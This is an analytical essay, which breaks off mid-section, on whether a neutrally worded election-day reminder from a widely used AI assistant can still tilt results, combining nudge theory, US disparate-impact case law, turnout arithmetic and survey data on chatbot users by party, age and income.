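# Whether a Uniform Nudge from a Dominant AI System Can Be Politically Neutral

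## The question and the argument behind it

Suppose that half the adults in a country use the same AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. On the day before a national election, the company that runs it shows everyone who opens the assistant the same line of text in the same spot, "Election day is Tuesday", with a link to a page for finding polling places. The line mentions no party or candidate. What would have to be true for the line to help one party more than another?

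A reminder to vote affects an election by bringing out people who would otherwise have stayed at home. If more of those people support one party than the other, that party benefits. This can happen because the assistant's users lean further towards one party than the country does, or because one party's supporters are more likely to act on a reminder. Either can be true even if the wording is neutral and the company doesn't want to help either side.

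The case is invented but plausible. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), though they are spread across several competing products. Before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said publicly that it monitors its models for bias to keep their responses "politically neutral". Such monitoring examines what the assistant writes, so a reviewer would find no political slant in "Election day is Tuesday" and would not learn who voted because of it. The case also assumes that the date and the link are correct. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of the voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. Direct evidence on how assistants affect turnout is new and limited, so most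 of what follows relies on research about Facebook and Google and on American election law.

### Nudges, defaults, rankings and reminders

The usual word for an influence like this one is "nudge", which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made popular. In *Nudge* (2008), they use it for any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes what they do, without forbidding any option or much altering their economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Their example closest to the voting reminder is an electronic sign at a Chicago rock festival during a heat wave, which alternated between the schedule of performances and advice to drink more water, which people were free to ignore.

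By this definition a nudge has to change behaviour, and a voting reminder may not. In a 2010 Facebook experiment, according to UC San Diego, users who saw a plain informational message voted at the same rate as users who saw nothing, while a version with photos of friends who had voted did raise turnout. A reminder that doesn't change anyone's behaviour can't favour one side, so the argument below matters only if the assistant's reminder works at least a little.

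Two other kinds of nudge come up whenever a machine presents choices. A default is what happens if a person does nothing. For example, a new phone rings a certain number of times before the call goes to voicemail, and most owners never change the number the manufacturer picked. A ranking is the order in which options appear, as when a cafeteria puts desserts at the start or end of the line. An assistant has both, since its election notices are either on or off until the user changes the setting, and it has to put one candidate first when it lists the candidates for mayor.

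Political professionals would describe the reminder as get-out-the-vote (GOTV) work, which means contacting potential voters to raise turnout, as when a volunteer knocks on doors the weekend before an election. Campaigns distinguish this from persuasion, which gives people reasons for a view. An assistant can also persuade, for instance when it compares two candidates' records on immigration for a voter who asked, but the reminder "Election day is Tuesday" gives no reason to prefer any candidate.

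Turnout work can hurt the other side even if it changes few minds. A post on the Oxford Politics Blog describes how the Bush campaigns of 2000 and 2004 worked to mobilise conservative Christians, and how the Obama campaign of 2008 did the same among African Americans, Latinos and college students. The campaigns gained by getting more people in those groups to vote, without having to change many minds, and the work was partisan because of whom they chose to mobilise. A platform could make that choice with software. The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* imagines Facebook showing a voting prompt to everyone except the users likely to oppose its chief executive's preferred candidate, and calls this "digital gerrymandering". The assistant's company doesn't select who gets the nudge, but people select themselves by choosing to use the assistant,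 and the question is whether that is enough to tilt the result.

### "Facially neutral" in American law

Lawyers would call the reminder facially neutral, because its wording does not distinguish between parties or groups. The term comes from American discrimination law, where judges have long had to decide how to handle rules that apply equally to everyone but burden some people much more than others. In the 1970s the Supreme Court set one standard for employers and another for governments.

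The employer's case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), arose at a power station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company had kept Black workers in its Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the all-white departments. When the company dropped that policy, it required a high-school diploma to move out of Labor. It also added two aptitude tests for new employees outside Labor on the day that Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act, took effect. Black and white workers faced the same requirements, but in the 1960 census 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men.

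The Supreme Court left in place the lower courts' finding of no intent to discriminate, but still ruled against the company. It held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", because Congress cared about the consequences of hiring rules as well as the motives behind them. Chief Justice Burger compared such practices to the fabled offer of milk to a stork and a fox, which is not equal if only one of them can drink from the dish.

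Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court declined to read the same rule into the Constitution. Applicants to the police force of Washington, D.C., had to score at least 40 out of 80 on a written test of verbal ability, and Black applicants failed at four times the rate of white applicants. The men who sued did not allege that anyone had meant to exclude them. The Court upheld the test, writing that it had never held a law unconstitutional "solely because it has a racially disproportionate impact"; the challenger has to show a discriminatory purpose. Unequal results still count as evidence of such a purpose, and sometimes they are so hard to explain in any other way that they nearly prove it. The justices worried that a rule based only on effects might require courts to strike down many taxes, welfare rules and licensing fees, because these often weigh more heavily on the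 poor, and so on the average Black citizen.

Neither decision governs a voting reminder from a private company. Title VII covers employment and does not protect political party, and the constitutional rule binds only governments. The cases are useful because the dispute over the reminder raises the same question of whether a uniform practice can be faulted for its effects when no harm was intended. Under the reasoning in *Davis*, a company that sends everyone the same reminder without meaning to help a side has done nothing wrong, while under *Griggs* its good intentions would not settle the question.

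Under *Griggs*, an employer could still keep a test that Black applicants failed more often than white applicants, provided the test measured fitness for the job. A company with an AI assistant might similarly defend its reminder by arguing that it helps people vote and that no equally useful version would have a smaller political tilt. Condemning every reminder with unequal effects therefore means applying a stricter standard than the Court applied to Duke Power.

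### Five premises

Journalists made the argument about Facebook long before ChatGPT existed. Just after the 2012 election, *The Atlantic* said there could be no pure get-out-the-vote effort "whose tide raises all votes", in a passage quoted in Philadelphia Magazine's *Facebook Peer Pressure May Have Doomed the Republicans*. Facebook's users were disproportionately young and female. Voters under 30 had just chosen Obama over Romney by 60 percent to 37, while Romney had won among those over 45. Four years later, an article listed as the Benton Institute's *How Facebook could swing the election* predicted that most of the people Facebook drove to the polls would vote Democratic because of "an accident of demographics". But before the 2020 election, BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's Voter Turnout Machine Could Be Trump's Secret Weapon In 2020* argued that the site's "I voted" button could help Trump,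 because Facebook's users had become older, less educated and more Republican. It added that, to Facebook's critics, no decision by a company of that size could be neutral.

So within eight years the expected beneficiary changed from one party to the other, although the prompt still named neither. This is good evidence that nobody can tell from the message which party it will help. It is also a reason for caution, because all three articles inferred the effect mainly from who used Facebook, and none had a count of the extra votes each party received.

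When the argument is applied to AI assistants, a "dominant" system is one used by so much of the electorate that no rival's influence reliably offsets its own.

1. The users of a dominant system differ from the electorate.
2. People respond unequally to the same prompt.
3. So a uniform prompt, one that every user gets at the same time, adds different numbers of votes for each party.
4. Neutrality requires that it not do so.
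5. Staying silent fails the same test.

The conclusion is that no choice open to such a system is neutral.

The first three premises are empirical. Surveys can show who uses an assistant, and experiments matched to voting records can show who responds to a reminder. Premise 3 does not strictly follow from the first two, because an assistant's users might differ from other voters in ways unrelated to party. The differences might also cancel, if the users lean towards one party but the other party's supporters among them respond more strongly. An exact cancellation would be a coincidence, so it is reasonable to expect some gap. Premise 3 is easy to accept because a gap of one vote is enough to make it true, but the premise alone is no cause for alarm. Whether the gap could decide an election is a separate question that has to be answered with numbers.

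Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims, but premise 4 defines neutrality in terms of votes gained, which is only one meaning of the word. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and that he thought neutrality of effect was impossible and trying to secure it futile. Someone who thinks neutrality depends on the company's aims, or on treating users alike, can accept premises 1 to 3 and still reject the conclusion.

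Whether a design can be neutral depends on what "neutral" means, as Thaler and Sunstein's book shows. Early on, they write that there is "no such thing as a 'neutral' design". Near the end, they endorse neutrality for ballots, where being listed first helps a candidate and people often think fairness requires a random order. The two passages are compatible. A random order still helps the candidate listed first, but it is neutral in the sense that officials did not choose that candidate.

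Even a reader who cares only about effects has to choose how to measure them. Suppose that 60 percent of voters support one party and a reminder raises both parties' totals by the same proportion. The larger party then gains more votes, which violates premise 4, but its share of the vote stays the same. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, also borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that an actor can be more or less neutral. If that is right, a company would have good reason to prefer a reminder that shifts a hundred votes to one that shifts a hundred thousand, even if the conclusion is true.

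Premise 5 rules out sending nothing as a way to stay neutral. The general reason, from Fisher and colleagues, is that declining to act or to take a position implicitly favours whichever side is already stronger. In an election, that might be the party whose supporters vote most reliably without prompting, and silence would leave its advantage in place. Whether this makes silence partisan depends on the baseline used for comparison. Silence adds nothing to either side if the baseline is the same election with no reminder from anyone, but it preserves a gap that a reminder might have narrowed if the baseline is an election in which every eligible person votes.

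The premise is also stronger for some nudges than for others. Thaler and Sunstein point out that a cafeteria has to put its food in some order, whereas education and advertising campaigns are optional. A reminder to vote is optional in the same sense, but an assistant asked to list candidates has to put one of them first unless it refuses. The difference is less clear once a reminder has become a habit. BuzzFeed News reported that by 2020 Facebook had run get-out-the-vote programmes in every general election since 2008. A critic could fairly have treated an election with the button as the normal one, in which case dropping the button would have been the act that changed who voted.

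## How equal treatment turns into unequal votes: the arithmetic

The partisan effect of a uniform reminder depends on four numbers for each group of voters: the group's size, the share who see the reminder, how much it raises their chance of voting, and how the extra voters divide between the parties.

### The formula

The net vote effect is the sum, over all groups, of eligible people × reach × response × partisan margin. In symbols:

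N = Σ (E × R × P × M)

Σ adds up the product in brackets for each group, such as voters under 30. E is the number of eligible voters in the group. R, the reach, is the share of them who see the reminder. P, the response, is the rise in the probability of voting among those who see it, in percentage points. M, the partisan margin, is one party's share minus the other's among the people who vote because of the reminder.

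If half of a group of 100,000 eligible people see the reminder, it reaches 50,000. If it raises their turnout by 0.4 percentage points, 200 people vote who would otherwise have stayed at home. If 120 of them vote Democratic and 80 vote Republican, the margin is 20 points and the group adds 40 net votes for the Democrats. Other groups may add to that total or subtract from it.

The four numbers multiply, so a group contributes little if any one of them is close to zero. Its contribution to a result depends on its size and turnout as well as on how lopsided its vote is. People who discuss elections tend to look only at the lopsidedness, which Grimmer, Marble and Tanigawa-Lau call a base-rate fallacy in *Measuring the Contribution of Voting Blocs to Election Outcomes*. A group of 10,000 voters who split 90 to 10 gives its favoured party a lead of 8,000 votes, while a group of 100,000 who split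 55 to 45 gives a lead of 10,000.

American campaigns estimate similar quantities for individual voters. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) describes three scores that campaigns calculate for each person in their databases: how likely the person is to vote, to support the candidate, and to respond to being contacted. Calling a supporter who always votes gains nothing, and a call that brings out an opponent's supporter adds a vote for the opponent. In Ohio in 2004, groups allied with the Democrats mostly contacted likely Democrats, whether or not those people needed prompting. By 2008 they focused their turnout work on likely Democrats who often didn't vote. Campaigns choose whom to contact so as to make their margin as large as possible, whereas the margin a company produces by reminding all its users depends on who those users are.

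The margin has to be measured among the people who vote only because of the reminder, since everyone else would have done the same without it. That margin can be very different from the whole group's. Suppose a group of 100,000 people is half Democrats and half Republicans, and 45,000 of the Republicans always vote but only 30,000 of the Democrats do. The group's margin is zero, and its usual voters lean Republican, but 20,000 of the 25,000 nonvoters are Democrats. A reminder that brings out 1% of the nonvoters in each party adds 200 Democratic votes and 50 Republican ones, a Democratic margin of 60 points among the added votes.

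### Why most election rules change few results

The political scientists Grimmer and Hersh (2024) apply the same kind of arithmetic to election laws in *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins*. Their model divides the population into the people a law targets and everyone else. For each group, it uses the group's size, its turnout with and without the law, and the Republican share of its votes. Multiplying size by turnout gives the group's total votes, and multiplying that total by the Republican share gives its Republican votes. The law's partisan effect is the Republican share of the whole vote with the law minus the share without it.

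Their opening example is a state where the Democrat has just won by 51 percent to 49. A Republican legislature then passes a law that makes voting harder for 4 percent of the electorate, a group that is 60 percent Democratic, and turnout in the group falls by 3 percentage points. Overall turnout falls by 0.12 points. In a state with a million eligible voters, the law deters 720 Democrats and 480 Republicans, which is a net shift of 240 votes. If the election were held again with everything else the same, the Democrat would win with 50.989 percent, a fall of 0.011 points. (That percentage treats the million as votes cast. If only half a million people voted, the same 240 votes would lower the Democratic share by about 0.022 points.)

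A much stronger measure still changes few outcomes. Grimmer and Hersh imagine a law that doubles turnout, from 25 to 50 percent, in a group that makes up 5 percent of a million-person electorate and votes 80 percent Democratic. The law would add 10,000 Democratic votes and 2,500 Republican ones. In a state where the rest of the electorate votes heavily Republican, the Republican lead would fall from 277,500 to 270,000. Grimmer and Hersh know of no modern change in election administration that raises turnout by 25 points.

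In real cases, it can be hard to tell even which party gains. Arizona used to reject ballots cast in the wrong precinct, and a lawyer for the Republican National Committee told the Supreme Court that ending the practice would put Republicans at a disadvantage. Grimmer and Hersh use the estimated race of the 3,800 affected voters to calculate that the rule deprived Democrats of 1,988 votes and Republicans of 1,812. The difference is under 200 votes, in a state that Donald Trump had carried by more than 90,000. After allowing for sampling error in the estimates of how each racial group votes, they find that the plausible effect of ending the practice ranges from a net Republican gain of 330 votes to a net Democratic gain of 684.

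Grimmer and Hersh give three reasons why effects like these are small: the laws touch few people, they barely change whether those people vote, and the people affected are politically mixed. Any one of these can be enough. The first would not apply to a dominant AI assistant, which might reach half the electorate. Its effect would be small only if it barely changed whether people vote or if the people it brought out were politically mixed.

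In their model, a law's effect on the result depends heavily on the size of the group it affects. They consider an evenly divided state where half the people vote, and calculate how a law could raise the Republican share by one point. If the law affected 2.5 percent of the electorate, all of them Democrats, it would have to lower their turnout by 40.2 points. If it affected 25 percent, again all Democrats, a fall of 5.2 points would be enough. The measures they consider alarming are therefore those that strongly affect the turnout of a large group with uniform politics. Their main historical case is Louisiana's constitution of 1898, which imposed poll taxes and residency requirements and exempted white men through a "Grandfather clause". In the median parish, registration among Black men fell from 88 percent in 1896 to 1 percent in 1900. If everyone voted along racial lines, the vote share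 of the candidate preferred by Black voters would have fallen from 55 percent to less than 2 percent.

They are also concerned about rules for recounts, because officials who decide which disputed ballots to count already know that the result is nearly tied. A uniform reminder is not much like either case, because the large group it reaches includes supporters of both parties and it goes out before anyone knows the count. If software sent the reminder only to one party's supporters, its reach would be closer to the Louisiana pattern, but its effect on each person would be far weaker.

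One objection to the finding of small effects is that a law discouraging one party's supporters also prompts that party to work harder at bringing them out, so the two effects offset each other. Grimmer and Hersh test this with a study in which voter identification laws made non-white citizens 4.1 percentage points more likely than white citizens to report hearing from a campaign. They assume that each extra contact was a personal visit, the most effective kind, and that it raised turnout by 4 points. Under those assumptions, the extra contact would have added about 958 Democratic and 337 Republican votes among Hispanic voters in Arizona in 2020, where Joe Biden won by nearly 10,500. Counter-mobilisation on that scale could not have hidden a large effect. Grimmer and Hersh also find no sign that identification laws affect turnout differently in swing states, where campaigns are most active.

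A company should therefore not rely on the disadvantaged party to cancel out the reminder's tilt. In the Arizona figures, a campaign effort that Grimmer and Hersh deliberately assumed to be effective yields fewer than 200 net votes per million people.

### Who is close to voting

Grimmer and Hersh generally assume that the voters a law adds or removes split between the parties in the same proportions as their group as a whole. In the opening example, the people deterred are 60 percent Democratic because the targeted group is. If they had been 70 percent Democratic, the net shift would have doubled to 480 votes. Grimmer and Hersh say that their argument does not depend on this assumption, and 480 votes in a million is still very few. But the partisan make-up of the few voters added or removed matters much more when a measure reaches half the electorate.

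Several researchers have studied how such people vote. *Regular Voters, Marginal Voters and the Electoral Effects of Turnout* (2014) used changes in weather and election dates, which alter who turns out for reasons unrelated to the candidates. People whose turnout depended on these changes were over 20 percentage points more supportive of the Democrats than regular voters.

Berry, Cox and Haile (2026), in *Selective Turnout, Voting Policy, and Partisan Bias*, reach a similar result for elections to the US House of Representatives in 2016, 2018 and 2020. They combined turnout records for all registered voters, roughly 170 million in each year, with precinct vote counts to estimate how much each kind of person minds the effort of voting and which party they prefer. They estimated that if this effort changed just enough to move turnout by 5 percent, Republicans would be a majority of the people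 who started or stopped voting in only 7 of 435 districts. An earlier version of the paper (Berry, Cox and Haile 2025) put the average Republican share of this group at 27 to 29 percent, a Democratic margin of more than 40 points.

Berry and colleagues also conclude that voting rules can matter more than Grimmer and Hersh allow. They estimate that Democrats would have lost their House majorities in 2018 and 2020 if the more permissive states had adopted restrictive rules. Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the change, since the restrictive scenario tightens many rules in many states at once and lowers turnout from 70 to 65 percent of registered voters. A House majority can also depend on a few close districts. The estimate relies on comparisons between states, and Berry and colleagues acknowledge that a state's rules may be related to other things that affect its elections. The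 estimate is a reason to doubt that small effects on votes always mean small effects on who governs, but weaker evidence about any single measure.

Other evidence from the same years points to a much smaller gap, or none. Good Authority, a political science site, describes work by Goidel, Moreira and Armstrong on the 15 percent of non-voters who seemed most likely to vote. In 2010 these people were 7.2 points more Democratic than voters, but by 2018 and 2020 they were very slightly less Democratic. Although one approach compares people's stated party and the other estimates how they would vote, the difference in their results is too large to ignore.

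The evidence for 2024 is also mixed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Evidence that Republicans are Now the Party that Benefits From High Voter Turnout* cites a New York Times/Siena study in support of the view that Republicans now gain from high turnout. But *Did non voters really flip Republican in 2024* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, cites a large academic survey in which registered non-voters were 53 percent Democrats and 29 percent Republicans. Neither finding is enough to predict the effect of a reminder, because many non-voters would ignore it.

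A company also can't safely infer the direction from its users' demographics, as journalists did with Facebook's. Grimmer and Hersh use survey data from 2020 to consider a policy that cuts turnout by 10 points among Americans with lower incomes and no college degree. The policy lowers the Republican share of the vote from 46.8 to 46.5 percent, even though it also lowers the Black share of the electorate from 10.9 to 10.3 percent, which might suggest a Republican gain. The Republican share falls because most of the people affected are not Black and most of their votes go to Republicans.

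### A reminder to a million people

To apply the formula to "Election day is Tuesday", suppose that a region has a million eligible people, half leaning towards party A and half towards party B. Suppose also that the reminder raises the probability of voting by 0.4 percentage points among everyone who sees it, and that anyone it brings out votes for the party they lean towards. These inputs are illustrative. The 0.4-point increase is of the same order as the gains of 0.2 to 0.3 points from text messages in VoteAmerica's *2018 cold SMS overview*, but an assistant's reminder might have a larger or smaller effect.

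If the assistant reaches 50 percent of A's supporters and 49 percent of B's, 250,000 A supporters and 245,000 B supporters see the line. It adds 1,000 votes for A and 980 for B, a net gain of 20 votes for A. The table compares this case with one where the gap in reach is larger and one where the company sends the reminder only to A's supporters.

| Who sees the reminder | Votes added for A | Votes added for B | Net vote effect |
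|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% of A's supporters, 49% of B's | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |
| 60% of A's supporters, 40% of B's | 1,200 | 800 | 400 |
| 50% of A's supporters, none of B's | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A uniform reminder to a mixed audience mostly cancels itself out. The 60–40 reminder adds 1,200 votes for A and 800 for B, so A gains only 400 votes on balance. The one-sided reminder brings out half as many people, but all 1,000 vote for A, so its net effect is two and a half times as large.

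The table assumes that both parties' supporters respond equally. Suppose instead that the assistant reaches half of each party's supporters, so its users match the electorate, but the 2,000 people it brings out split about 72 to 28, like the marginal voters in Berry and colleagues' estimates. The net effect is about 880 votes, more than twice that of the 60–40 gap in reach. Goidel, Moreira and Armstrong's figures suggest a nearly even split, which would make the net effect close to zero. A company that checked only whether its users were politically representative could therefore miss most of the effect.

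### No effect and negligible effect

Unequal reach and unequal response cancel out only when reach multiplied by response is the same for both sides. Suppose the assistant reaches 60 percent of A's supporters and 40 percent of B's. If the response is 0.4 points among A's supporters and 0.6 points among B's, each side gains 1,200 votes and the net effect is zero. If the response among B's supporters is 0.59 points instead, A gains 20 more votes than B.

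Even equal reach and response would rarely produce a tie, because chance affects who acts on a reminder. Suppose 250,000 people on each side see it and each independently has a 0.4 percent chance of voting because of it. Each party's expected gain is 1,000 votes, but the actual gains would typically differ by around 45 votes and would be equal only about 1 percent of the time. So if neutrality of effect requires the margin between the parties to stay exactly the same, almost no reminder that works is neutral. The most a company could aim for is an expected difference close to zero. The 20-vote effect in the table would be smaller than the variation from chance.

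The 60–40 reminder can change who wins only if the race is very close and the reminder favours the side that would otherwise lose. If 600,000 of the million people vote, a lead of one percentage point is 6,000 votes, 15 times the reminder's effect. Leads that small are fairly unusual. Grimmer and Hersh note that even among contested races decided by 10 points or less, only about a tenth are decided by less than one.

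In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush received 2,912,790 votes and Al Gore 2,912,253, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Federal Elections 2000*. That 537-vote difference decided the presidency. Scaled up to the 5.8 million people who voted for either man, the 20-vote effect becomes about 117 votes, too few to change the result. The 400-vote effect becomes about 2,300, more than four times Bush's lead. At the same response, a reminder would have reversed the outcome if the share of Gore's supporters it reached was 5 points higher than the share of Bush's. An equal tilt the other way would have slightly widened Bush's lead.

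An assistant's national reminder also affects many contests at once, because the people who respond to it vote for president, Congress and local offices on the same day. Brookings' *Why Voter Mobilization Matters* (2016) points out that when a campaign brings out 500 Republicans for a state assembly race, it also provides votes for other Republicans on the ballot. An effect that is negligible in the presidential race could decide another race, and the company has to send the reminder before it knows which races will be that close.

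## Who is reached, and what dominance changes

American Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use an AI assistant. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, in which 49 percent said they use chatbots, the survey's word for assistants. With independents counted under the party they lean towards, the figure was 49 percent for Republicans and 50 percent for Democrats. Given sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about two points higher among Republicans to four points higher among Democrats. If the reminder raised everyone's chance of voting by 0.4 points, even a four-point gap in reach would add only about 80 net votes in the example region of a million people above.

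Chatbot use varies much more by age and income. In the same survey, 66 percent of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 61 percent of those aged 30 to 49, 42 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 23 percent of those 65 and over. The figure was 66 percent for upper-income adults and 41 percent for lower-income adults. It was 70 percent for Asian adults and between 46 and 49 percent for white, Black and Hispanic adults.

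A reminder appears in one product, so that product's users matter more than chatbot users in general. The table combines figures from two Pew Research Center charts based on the same survey: *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) and *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (2026).

| Share who ever use it | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ | Men | Women |
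|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 61% | 19% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini | 24% | 30% | 11% | 29% | 20% |
| Copilot | 17% | 17% | 10% | 22% | 13% |
| Grok | 8% | 9% | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| Claude | 6% | 10% | 1% | 9% | 4% |

ChatGPT has as many women as men among its users, while Grok has nearly three men for every woman. American men vote Republican more often than women do, but men who use Grok may not vote like other men. Concluding that a reminder in Grok helps Republicans would therefore be the same kind of guess from demographics that journalists made about Facebook.

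Few surveys report use of individual AI products by party. The market-research firm EMI found that 56 percent of Republicans had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days, compared with 51 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of independents. These levels are higher than Pew's, even though Pew asked about any use at all. Either use grew between the two surveys or EMI's sample has a larger share of chatbot users than the country does, so the five-point gap between Republicans and Democrats is weak evidence about the electorate.

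All of these surveys are American. In a country whose parties divide more sharply by age, the same pattern of use would produce a wider gap between the parties.

### More frequent use among Democrats

Another large survey appears to contradict Pew's even split. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used a Gallup panel of American workers and found that 27.8 percent of Democrats used AI at work at least a few times a week in late 2025, compared with 22.5 percent of Republicans. In the spring of 2024, the figures were 13.2 and 9.6 percent.

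Both results can be right because they measure different things. Pew counted anyone who ever uses a chatbot, including retired people and those who only use one at home. Bloom and Makridis counted workers who often use AI for work, including tools other than chatbots. If half of each party uses chatbots but more of the Democrats have office jobs, a survey of all users will find no gap and a survey of frequent users at work will find one. Pew also sorted independents by the party they currently lean towards, while Bloom and Makridis sorted them by the last party they had named and dropped those who had never named one.

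Jobs and education seem to explain the gap in AI use between Democrats and Republicans. In Bloom and Makridis's sample, 57 percent of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30 percent of Republicans, and the gap disappeared once they controlled for education, industry and occupation. This helps answer whether party affiliation itself makes people adopt AI, but it doesn't change whom a reminder reaches. If Democrats see the reminder more often because more of them have degrees, it still produces extra Democratic votes.

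A notice that appears for one day reaches only the people who open the assistant that day, so its reach depends on how often people use the assistant. In a March 2026 survey, Ipsos (2026) found that 34 percent of people who had used AI in the past week had used it on one day, 49 percent on two to five days and 16 percent nearly every day. If the middle group averaged three and a half days, about 44 percent of a week's users would use AI on a typical day. Ipsos also found that 31 percent of adults had used ChatGPT in the past week. If ChatGPT users follow the same pattern as AI users overall, a one-day notice in ChatGPT would reach about 14 percent of adults, or about a third of the share who told Pew they use ChatGPT (44 percent of adults).

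Suppose that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to open the assistant on a given day, by the same proportion that Bloom and Makridis found for frequent use at work. The notice would then reach about 15.5 percent of Democrats and 12.5 percent of Republicans. If it raised turnout by 0.4 points among the people it reached, Democrats would gain about 60 net votes per million eligible people. Leaving the notice up for a week would reach more people and give occasional users more chance to see it.

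Headline figures can also overstate a notice's reach because one brand covers several products. Of the people who told Ipsos they had used Gemini, 47 percent had seen an AI summary at the top of Google's search results, and only 39 percent had typed a question into Gemini's own site or app. A notice shown only in the app would miss most of them.

### Why balance by party is not enough

An assistant that reaches exactly half of each party may still reach more of one party's infrequent voters than of the other's. In the same region of a million people, suppose that a reminder raises the chance of voting by 2 points, but only for a fifth of each party's supporters, or 100,000 people in each party. Suppose these people are under 30 in party A and between 50 and 64 in party B. At Pew's rates of use, the assistant reaches 66,000 of them in party A and 42,000 in party B. The reminder adds 1,320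 votes for A and 840 for B, a net gain of 480 for A. That is more than the 400 votes from the 60–40 reminder, even though a survey of the assistant's users would show equal numbers from each party.

The example exaggerates, since each party has persuadable non-voters of every age. Young people and people with low incomes both vote less often than average, but young people are more likely than average to use an assistant, while people with low incomes are less likely. A reminder in an assistant therefore reaches many 22-year-old graduates and relatively few cleaners in their fifties, and the tilt depends on how the infrequent voters in each group would vote.

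User bases also change quickly between elections. In February 2026, the polling firm SSRS (2026) found that 52 percent of Americans had used a major AI platform in the past week. By May, the figure was 65 percent, according to SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026). Over the same period, weekly use of Gemini rose from 25 to 38 percent and weekly use of Claude from 4 to 9 percent, according to PPC Land (2026). Epoch AI (2026), a research institute working with Ipsos, found a smaller rise for Claude between March and April, from 3.0 to 4.3 percent, so the exact pace is uncertain. But a company that checked its users' politics in February would be relying on old figures by the midterm elections in November.

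New users may differ politically from existing ones. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later, while the gap for Anthropic, which makes Claude, was one point. People often use products from companies they dislike, so a gap in reputation may not lead to a gap in use. If it did, ChatGPT's user base would become more Republican even if OpenAI left its reminder unchanged.

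### Selection by asking

The reminder considered so far appears to everyone who opens the assistant. A company might prefer to show it only to people who bring up voting, which is less intrusive and still applies the same rule to all users. The people who see it would then have selected themselves twice, first by opening the assistant and then by bringing up voting.

Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8 percent of U.S. adults said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for information about the coming elections. The share was 11 percent among adults under 50 and 4 percent among older adults, according to a news report on the same Pew survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of those users, 40 percent wanted information about registration, polling places or voting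 by mail, or about 3 percent of all adults.

Other surveys find more use, partly because they ask different questions. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton University researchers in the Algorithms+Elections Project, cites estimates that 8 to 40 percent of adults have used AI for election information. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), based on a March poll of 1,000 adults, 56 percent said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44 percent sometimes do. Some of them only wanted to check a claim they had seen online, so they would not see a notice triggered by questions about how to vote.

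The people who ask also seem to be more settled in their politics than those who don't. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from the newsletter caucusai (2026), reports a May poll in which 15 percent of 1,892 registered voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. The figure was 17 percent among people planning to vote Republican, 15 percent among those planning to vote Democratic and 9 percent among the undecided. The undecided were also less likely to say they would use any other source, including news articles and friends. The poll measured intentions rather than actual use, and it excluded unregistered people, who may need a reminder most.

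A field study in California shows how strongly interest in politics determines who uses election information, even when people receive it without asking. For *How Content Preferences Limit the Reach of Voting Aids* (2016), Mummolo and Peterson worked with the *Sacramento Bee*, which had produced an interactive online guide to the candidates in the state's 2014 primary. Before the primary, the newspaper emailed about 54,000 readers a direct link to the guide and recorded who clicked. Among the 40,188 readers whose incomes it could estimate, only 1.6 percent of even the highest-income group clicked.

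Mummolo and Peterson then surveyed the readers about their interest in politics and matched the answers of 2,920 people to their clicks. About 7.5 percent of those who were very interested in public affairs had opened the guide. Almost nobody with "not much interest" had, and none of those who followed the campaigns "hardly at all" had. The readers were on a newspaper's mailing list and probably care more about news than the average citizen, so a smaller share of the general public would probably have clicked on the same email.

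Mummolo and Peterson also used the emails as an experiment, comparing three separate appeals, to civic duty, concern about school funding and interest in partisan conflict, with a plain invitation to use the guide. The civic-duty and partisan-conflict versions raised the share of people who opened the email by 1.6 and 1.4 percentage points. But none of the appeals produced more clicks than the plain invitation, and the school-funding version lowered the click rate by half a percentage point. The appeals were no more effective among readers with little interest in politics. The experiment can't show whether a plain invitation is better than none, because it measured use of the guide by clicks on the emailed link.

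Unlike the guide, a reminder from an assistant that "Election day is Tuesday" helps as soon as someone reads it. Its link to a page for finding polling places is more like the *Bee*'s link, and mostly people who already meant to vote will follow it. A notice that appears only when someone asks about voting reaches the same kind of people even before anyone clicks the link.

This makes a large effect unlikely in either direction. If 3.2 percent of the million people in the example see the notice and it raises their turnout by 0.4 points, it adds 128 votes. Even if these split 60 to 40, the net effect is about 26 votes. The increase in turnout could be much larger, though, because some people who ask where to vote may already intend to go and need only the address. To match the 400 net votes of the 60–40 reminder, the notice would have to raise turnout by a little over 6 points among the people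 who see it.

### The largest possible gap in reach

Reaching more people increases how much an assistant can tilt an election through differences in reach, but only until it reaches half of the electorate.

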